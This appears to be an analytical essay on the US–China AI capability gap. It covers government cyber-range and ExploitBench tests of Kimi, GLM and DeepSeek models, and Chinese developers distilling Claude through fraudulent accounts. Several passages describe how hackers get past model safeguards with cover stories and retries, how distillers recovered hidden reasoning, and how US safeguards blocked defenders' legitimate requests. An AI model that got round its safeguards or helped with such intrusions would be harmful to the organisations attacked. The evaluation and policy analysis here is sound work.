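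Some of the unreliability comes from the software and hardware around the model. The essay describes a user who asked a small Qwen model to repeat a job that Claude Code had completed with an Opus model. With room for 32,000 tokens of conversation, the model lost information, including which folder it was working in. With room for 128,000, it finished on the first attempt. In another case, a program that passed on Qwen's commands shortened the number 50306 to 503. A well-equipped government unit could fix such problems without a better model.

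Other Chinese writers blame the tests. In an article on 网易, the technology outlet 新智元 complains that US standards have long mismeasured what Chinese AI can do at work. Its main example is the Vals Index, which combines tests in finance, programming, law and tax, weighted by each field's share of the US economy. One task covers an American health insurer's obligations under US rules. The index leaves out manufacturing, which makes up over a quarter of China's economy. Qwen4-Max scores slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Vals Index, with 61.7% against 60.9%, but Kimi leads by 49.9 to 44.6 on CKII, a new Chinese index of office work.

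The complaint is fair for a Chinese company buying an AI model. But a reversed order between two Chinese models doesn't show how far they are from Claude or GPT, and American insurance rules can't explain low scores in physics or command-line research. The firm behind CKII also earns its money from data and model testing.

CAICT, a government research institute, has also compared more than 30 Chinese and foreign models and agents. Claude Fable 5.2 came first, and MiniMax-M4 was the only Chinese model in the top ten, as 每经网 reported on 9 December in *中国信通院全球大模型测试结果公布 MiniMax M4是前10中唯一的国产大模型* (2026). Artificial Analysis got almost the same result, and CAICT has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic.

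## Tests of hacking ability

General benchmarks include many tasks that hackers rarely do, such as competition mathematics and tax forms. Tests of hacking are more relevant to the popular argument, which began with a hacking operation. Hacking is also the work for which a Chinese agency is most likely to need a US model.

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack program and, separately, whether it could attack a whole network.

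### Turning a flaw into an attack program

ExploitBench, the first test, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks uses a real flaw from 2024 or later in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model receives the flaw and its official fix, so the test doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. Seunghyun Lee (2026) points out in *ExploitBench* that many older tests counted a crash as a successful attack. ExploitBench instead has 16 milestones, from running the faulty line of code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can make the target run any code.

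The table shows the results of both tests. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading US models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress in the network attack | step 28.5 of 32 | step 17 | step 11 |

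Models earn credit for early milestones, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any attacks. The second row matters more than the first because a hacker who wants to take over a computer gains little from a program that only crashes the browser.

The institutes did not name the leading US models, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. This makes the result hard to apply to hackers, who may not have had access to those models. In May, Lee had found a "sharp capability split" between models sold to the public and those developers kept private. According to the security company Bugcrowd, the best public model in that study was GPT-5.5, which achieved full code execution on only two of the 41 flaws.

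For the US average to be 20, at least one model must have done ten times as well as GPT-5.5 did in May. It may have been a newer public model, or GPT-5.5 itself may have done better under the institutes' conditions. It may also have been a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. If so, much of the difference between 20 and zero reflects the gap between restricted and public models, rather than between US and Chinese ones. A hacker limited to public models would then have lost much less capability by using a Chinese model instead of GPT-5.5.

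### Attacking a simulated network

The second test takes place on a cyber range, or practice network. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers in four separate parts, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Kimi K3 completed about half of the steps on average. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so this was less than half of the work. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had finished it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

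If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about the same chance as either of those two models has in one attempt. A failed attempt on this range uses up only tokens, because the network has no defenders and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The designers also planted a route for the attacker to find. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it has access.

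Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. CAISI's overall hacking score for the model is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores also cover other kinds of hacking. Browsers are among the best-protected software in common use, whereas the break-ins that Hunt.io confirmed in September relied on exposed services, old software and stolen passwords. ExploitBench does not measure how well a model can use any of these.

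### The lag in months

UK AISI had tested two other Chinese models shortly before. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the estimated lag of four to seven months that NDTV reported. The estimate covers only hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying it to other abilities, so it doesn't conflict with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind in general ability.

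UK AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and breaking codes, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job.

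The institute's earlier estimate of six to ten months covers open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GTG-1002 was using Claude at the end of that period, so the group probably got a better hacking tool than it could have downloaded. CAISI found that even Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1. These tests are better evidence than the operation itself that the group had a practical reason to prefer Claude, but they don't show that the group would have failed with DeepSeek.

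Because US models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that rate, a developer who is *m* months ahead has models that can handle tasks

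2^(*m* ÷ 4.7)

times as long. For a lead of four to seven months, the factor is between 1.8 and 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than this trend, which would make the factor larger.

Separately, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that GLM-5, an earlier Chinese model, is 5.7 months behind the best closed models. It also shows that the token limit matters a lot. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failed tasks with a limit of ten million tokens raised that figure to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase is more than the model would gain from seven months of progress at UK AISI's rate. A hacker with a weaker model may therefore make up for some of the lag by letting it work longer.

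Longer runs are also cheaper on Chinese models. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if DeepSeek got stuck at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newest US models

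On 8 December 2026, UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compares the Chinese model with a restricted Anthropic model from June. UK AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. The test used three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

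| Range | Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Harder version; the model starts outside with no login details | Finished 1 of 10 | Never finished; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
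| Zero Energy | Well-secured company with no planted route for the attacker | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the two models could still differ considerably. A model that succeeds half the time has about a one-in-six chance of finishing three or fewer of ten attempts. UK AISI also did not test the writing of attack programs, which was Kimi K3's weakest area in July. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. It is unknown whether that training improved its ExploitBench results. The model matched Mythos 5 on networks even though Moonshot cut hacking data from its training, but the cut may have affected other hacking skills more.

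Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". But US models had improved again by then. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

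Kimi has caught up with a restricted US model from June, but it scored zero out of 12 on the hardest range in the same month that UK AISI reported a perfect score for the best public US model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulated company had no security team watching and that a setup error gave Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

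### Tests by security specialists

Some specialists outside government have found smaller gaps. In April 2026, Lebovic reported in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, beat Claude Opus 4.6 at penetration testing, which is breaking into a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

Lebovic's test has ten scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic and colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the flaw without help. It can use up to five million tokens in one version of the test and 25 million in the other. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. An earlier large Qwen model did badly on the test despite good scores on public benchmarks, which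 suggests that the test detects models that are good only at benchmarks. Even a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

The best US models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1, and Lebovic agrees that American developers lead. He and UK AISI differ on the size of the lead. The institute found that GLM-5.2, from June, had only just caught up with Opus 4.6, while Lebovic's results put GLM-5.1, from two months earlier, ahead of Opus 4.6.

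UK AISI concedes that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its setup to suit them. Lebovic's test has only ten scenarios, so two or three lucky successes can change the order of the models, and outsiders can't repeat it because it is based on private flaws. If Claude refused some tasks, its score would reflect its safeguards as well as its skill.

Koyalwar, of the security company ProjectDiscovery, gave closed and open-weight models the same website-hacking tasks and studied how they approached them. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports that the leading open-weight models did nearly as well as the closed ones, and that many failures came from poor execution rather than a lack of knowledge. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar argues that a success rate reveals almost nothing about what a model can do or how far it is from doing the whole job.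 SRLabs, a German security company, concludes in *Beyond Fable* that an open-weight model running on a client's own computers can review software almost as well as the best cloud models, provided it has the right software around it. SRLabs found that a combination of local and cloud models worked best.

These specialists tested websites and ordinary company software, which are easier targets than the Chrome browser. Their results are compatible with ExploitBench if Chinese models are good enough for common weaknesses but fall behind on the best-protected programs.

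### 360's claim to have a Chinese Mythos

The Chinese security company 360 says it has built a rival to Mythos. It first claimed to have found about 1,000 flaws with AI's help, some of them at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*). Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who studied the company's announcements, said 360 seemed to be presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos, even if some of its claims were overstated (Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026)). Experts thought the system sped up separate stages of the research (OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*).

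In June 2026, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a new tool, Tulongfeng, as the "Chinese Mythos". TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reports that the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. The rest may be waiting for review, but some may be trivial or mistaken.

360 counted only its own finds, and nobody has given Tulongfeng and Mythos the same software to search for the same length of time. A count of flaws also depends on how much software the company searched and how many people helped. Zhou admitted that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* explains that 360 tries to compensate by combining its models with automated tools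 and the knowledge of its security staff. A state hacking unit with skilled people could do the same, so the gap between two countries' hackers may be smaller than the gap between their models.

### What a hacker can actually use

The government institutes tested the US models with safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. A hacker with an ordinary account gets GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. Mythos is even harder to get, because in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it, as Martin reports.

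The Chinese models rarely refused. Kimi K3 attempted everything the institutes asked, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but complied when the testers repeated the request. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if a Chinese developer trained a model to refuse, hackers who downloaded it could usually retrain it to comply.

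Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in by an OpenAI model because the US services had blocked its requests. That made GLM-5.2 more useful for analyzing the attack, despite its lower test scores. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the US services' safeguards could not distinguish an attacker from a defender, who has to submit real attack code for analysis.

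A simple calculation shows when safeguards outweigh ability. Let *s* be the chance that a model completes an attack with its safeguards off, and *q* the chance that a hacker gets the whole attack past the safeguards. The chance of success is then about

*s* × *q*.

On The Last Ones, the best closed model succeeded in 70% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 10%, so Kimi K3 would be the better choice only if *q* were below one in seven. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro did at least as well as Mythos 5 even with Mythos's safeguards off, so a hacker would have no reason to try to get past those safeguards. On Zero Energy, Kimi K3.1 Pro never succeeded, and a hacker with any real chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards would do better with the US model.

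The value of *q* can be low even if the safeguards rarely intervene. If each step in a 32-step attack has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, and one block ends the attack, about 19% of attacks (0.95³²) get through. But hackers can retry a blocked step, and a cover story like those of GTG-1002 and Slime22 can prevent many refusals. Neither institute has published a value of *q* for a determined state group, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the US models' measured lead such a group can use.

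## Chinese developers' use of US models to train their own

Like hackers, Chinese AI companies have to get past the safeguards on US models. According to US officials and Anthropic, these companies send Claude and GPT millions of requests and train their own models on the answers. They depend on US models differently from hackers, because a company that loses access to Claude keeps whatever its model has already learned, though its next improvement may be slower and more expensive. The practice also looks like better evidence that China is behind than anything hackers do, since developers seem to have little to learn from a model worse than their own.

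### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at repairing software might collect thousands of broken programs and ask the teacher to repair each one. It would then run the repaired programs, throw away those that don't work, and train the student on the rest.

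Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, one token at a time. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens, given everything before it. The sum would be zero if every *p* were 1.

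Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original distillation method, from 2015, used more information. The student model learned to match all of the teacher model's probabilities, such as 70% for one possible next word and 20% for another. Customers of a closed model see little more than the words it picks, so Chinese developers can't use the original method on Claude.

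SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a teacher model's reasoning can be more useful than its final answer because it teaches a method. A repaired program shows which line to change, while the reasoning also shows what the teacher checked first and which explanations it ruled out. Partly for this reason, Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic says that Chinese developers have recovered some of the original reasoning.

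The benefits are uneven. A developer with no training programme of its own for some skill can gain a lot quickly, according to Interconnects, but researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make a student model worse. The student also misses whatever the developer didn't think to ask or the teacher refused to answer. Anthropic warns that it doesn't pick up the teacher's safeguards either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from one of the accused developers in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.

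### What US officials and Anthropic allege

The accusations began in January 2025, when OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' output. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence when Fortune (2025) asked. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of large-scale distillation in an April 2026 memo.

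The US government's most detailed public account of this practice is a joint warning of 8 September 2026, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much worse its model would have been without it.

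The agencies also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about the campaigns is much weaker involvement than ordering or funding them, and "likely" shows that the agencies are making a judgement. The warning therefore doesn't show that the Chinese state organised the campaigns.

Some of the details look unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. Later updates of V3 could have used GPT-5, so the list may combine several models and periods. The list of 18 models for Moonshot counts one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to determine which US models were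 used to train a particular Chinese model.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. It accuses seven Chinese developers and says it has high confidence that they were responsible. Five are also on the agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table also includes the counts from Anthropic's first accusation, in February 2026, as Interconnects reports them. The last column divides the later count by the length of the period it covers.

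| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Per day, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
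| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, on subjects such as software engineering and long agent tasks. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic says the resulting material went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted can't explain all three models, because Lebovic was already testing a Qwen 3.6 model in April, before the period the count covers.

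Not all of these exchanges became training data. The totals for DeepSeek and Moonshot include customer requests they secretly passed to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Z.ai used many of its requests to have Claude clean up answers it had already collected. Claude also graded other models' answers and helped Alibaba build software for training, help that a count of copied answers leaves out.

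The White House's accusation against Moonshot has less published support. Kratsios said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder, and the three agencies make the same charge. But Anthropic, which has the logs, says the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus-class models, and that most of the requests it saw Moonshot forward over ten days went to Opus. It mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or Mythos. The only attempt on Fable that it describes in detail was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the safeguards. Anthropic may be withholding information, or the government may have other sources. For now, the evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is good, but the evidence that K3's abilities come from Fable is much weaker.

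Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and much of the evidence for distillation can come only from US companies' logs. The agencies may have relied on the same logs, so their warning may not be independent evidence.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had already called the April memo "pure slander". In a commentary on the memo, Fudan University (2026) argued that the United States wants to keep AI competition aligned with its own interests.

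None of this answers the specific charges. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not dispute the technical account of how the companies had sent their requests, and that no company was known to have published a rebuttal. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' warning. Their silence isn't an admission, since a company might say nothing either because it had broken a supplier's terms or because it wanted to stay out of a diplomatic quarrel.

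### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Researchers who train models tend to think that distillation matters less than US officials say. Interconnects wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect a new model noticeably. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges would together amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the US-built open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training. Interconnects thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but still did not consider it crucial.

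Anthropic's later counts are far higher. Assuming the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times what Olmo 3 used. This estimate is rough, because some exchanges may have been short and a developer may discard most of what it collects, but after September it is hard to dismiss distillation as too small to matter.

The better objection comes from *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. It argues that a teacher model's answers mainly give the student model a start, and that the largest gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning. In this stage, the student attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Because the student has to learn from its own attempts, a developer can't get these gains from a teacher's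 answers.

Starting with a teacher model's answers can still save a lot of computing. If a model solves a type of task with probability *p*, it needs an average of 1 ÷ *p* attempts for each success that it can learn from. In an invented example, an untrained student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and training on a few thousand of the teacher's answers raises that to one in 20. At the beginning of the process, the developer then needs 20 attempts per success instead of 1,000, or 98% fewer. Distillation could therefore be very valuable to a company that is short of chips, even if it is unnecessary in principle.

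DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without first training on example solutions. The Zyphra researcher points out that the original R1 paper describes a version that learned through reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient and the result was somewhat odd. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as US companies do through firms such as Scale and Surge. The researcher suspects that they prefer to copy from models because it is much cheaper.

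Interconnect, another newsletter, argues that large Chinese companies have the least need to distil US models, and names Xiaomi and ByteDance as companies with excellent data. Xiaomi turned out to be on Anthropic's list, so having excellent data doesn't stop a company from distilling. ByteDance is on neither list, although it made the Chinese model that ranked highest on Arena in March 2026. It may have distilled US models without anyone noticing, but if it didn't, a Chinese company can get close to the top of at least one ranking without distilling them.

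Like hackers, developers can use a model without relying on it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US developer Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for an early stage of training its model Inkling, and few would conclude from this that the United States is behind. But Thinking Machines could get those answers legally and easily, while Alibaba ran thousands of false accounts to get Claude's, which suggests that it valued them highly. That may be because Claude was better than Qwen, or because Alibaba was short of the computing power to produce similar data itself.

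Measuring how much a Chinese model relies on a US model would require training the same model with and without the US model's answers and comparing the scores. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The Chinese developers could make this comparison for their own models but have not published one.

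### Whether a student has to stay behind

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a much stronger conclusion on the day of the agencies' warning, saying that because Chinese companies distil US models, "they can never get ahead of us". He is partly right, because a developer can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. One that only copied US models would always trail them by the time it takes to collect their answers, then train and test its own model.

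But that delay can be short. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot needed at most 37 days to use Fable 5's answers, because K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. At the average rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, models gain about 1.4 points in 37 days, and K3 was about five points behind Fable 5. Even if US progress had sped up by then, the time needed for copying probably explains less than half of the gap. The rest must have other causes, such as imperfect copying or a shortage of computing power.

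Chinese models were also behind before the alleged campaigns began. Their lag on Epoch AI's index was longest in May 2024, months before the earliest distillation that the agencies describe, and has been much shorter since. The shorter lag is consistent with distillation helping Chinese companies keep up, since better US models give them better training data, but other improvements in Chinese research would also have shortened it. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

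A student model can also overtake its teacher. Interconnects notes that Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Opus into Sonnet. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each US model, which could produce a student with fewer weaknesses than any one of its teachers. Reinforcement learning can then improve it further. A company will stay behind if it depends on its teachers for every advance, but may not if it uses them only to get started.

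### Kimi K3's weakness at writing attack programs

Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 came close to the best US models on several general tests in July 2026 but could not complete any attack in ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attack programs. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so K3 would have seen few good answers on that subject. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with these filters off, so they measured abilities that distillers could not easily have copied.

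This is a reasonable hypothesis, but K3's ordinary lag would lead to much the same result. K3's general level was that of US models from February and March, and even GPT-5.5, which is newer than those models, completed only two of the 41 attacks in May. A model with a 2-in-41 chance of completing each attack would fail all of them about 13% of the time, and a slightly weaker model would do so more often. K3's failure to complete any is therefore not very surprising for a model of its general level, whatever its training data contained.

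K3 was also far behind some US models on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Claude's filters don't block mathematics, so blocked answers can't explain this weakness. K3 may have trouble with the hardest tasks in any field.

Z.ai's models make the hypothesis harder to defend. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as a US model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. If refusals had left a hole in its training, hacking should have been its weaker side. (GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 on ExploitBench, though, so the hypothesis might still hold for writing attack programs.)

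Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%, although both have the same base model, according to KrASIA. There are two explanations for the jump:

- Z.ai says it came from practice. The company let the model work on hacking tasks in controlled environments, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- Anthropic says that Z.ai also distilled hacking skills from a US model. Z.ai turned public collections of software flaws into exercises and tried to get solutions from Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, it took them from another US company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them.

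Both could be true. If Anthropic's account is right, the safeguards kept a distiller from getting what it wanted from Fable, which supports one part of The Decoder's idea. But they protected only that model, and Z.ai found another one to distill.

A developer could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of one base model on a teacher's answers, leaving the hacking answers out for one of them. If The Decoder is right, the copy trained without those answers should do much worse on ExploitBench and about as well on everything else. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking abilities even from exchanges that contain little about hacking. It doesn't say whether those abilities include writing complete attack programs. If they do, gaps in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason for K3's failure.

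A second experiment would give K3 more practice at hacking without using another model as a teacher. If K3 improved quickly, that would show it could learn the skill without a US model's answers. GLM-5.3 comes close to this case, but the alleged distillation makes it unreliable as evidence. It does show that Chinese models did not all share the weakness for long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Moonshot released K3, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attack programs on its own.

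## Chips, unreleased models and how long the gap may last

On most controlled tests, Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best US ones. That lag could grow, shrink or disappear, although people who make the popular argument assume it will last. The supply of AI chips is the factor most likely to change it.

### How the lag has moved since 2023

In late 2022, soon after the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, some experts thought US AI was at least three years ahead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that the lead shrank to months with DeepSeek's R1 and then, in July 2026, seemingly to weeks, when Moonshot and Alibaba presented new models. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, the South China Morning Post.)

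Epoch AI's capability index shows a less steady path. The table below lists some of the Chinese models that set a national record and compares each with US models on the day it came out. The table usually gives the lag as a range because US scores rise in jumps, and a Chinese model's score often falls between two US scores.

| Chinese model | Release | Points behind the best US model | Lag in months |
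|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 3.0 | 14 or more |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.6 | 3 to 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4 to 5 |

Most of the catching up happened in 2024. No Chinese model had scored higher than GPT-4 until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B that September, when GPT-4 was 18 months old. The lag then grew again and has gone up and down since, although China would have drawn level in the first half of 2025 if the 2024 trend had continued. The day before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the best Chinese model was more than nine months behind.

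Small changes in the table are within the margin of error, but no Chinese model in it came within weeks of the leading US models in 2026. Kimi K3 came closer on Artificial Analysis's old tests, trailing by less than two months.

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

The same lag in time means a larger gap in capability when the leader speeds up, as US developers have done. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained about six points a year before developers trained them to reason step by step, and the best reasoning models have gained about 14 a year. A six-month lag used to mean a gap of about three points and now means about seven. Epoch AI also fitted a single line to all the leading models and found that progress almost doubled in speed from April 2024.

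The effect is larger for the length of task that a model can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that this length, or time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At this pace, the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro means that the best US models can handle tasks about 4.7 times as long (2^(8 ÷ 3.6)). The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, so a model eight months behind would manage just under six hours, a difference of 21 hours. If both sides keep doubling, in another 3.6 months the horizons will be 54 and nearly 12 hours, and the same eight-month lag will amount to a difference of 42 hours.

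The factor depends heavily on the length of the lag. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would give a factor of 2.3. The factor also depends on the speed of progress. If horizons doubled only every seven months, a lag of eight months would give a factor of 2.2.

The whole calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same trend as US ones, only later. METR has tested few recent Chinese models, so nobody can confirm this from its data. If Chinese horizons double every *f* months and US ones every 3.6, the lag changes each month by

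1 − 3.6 ÷ *f*

months. With *f* at five months, China would fall another 3.4 months behind every year. With *f* at three months, China would be catching up, but an eight-month lag would still take 40 months to disappear. A follower that has only a slightly better growth rate remains a follower for years.

### Computing power inside China

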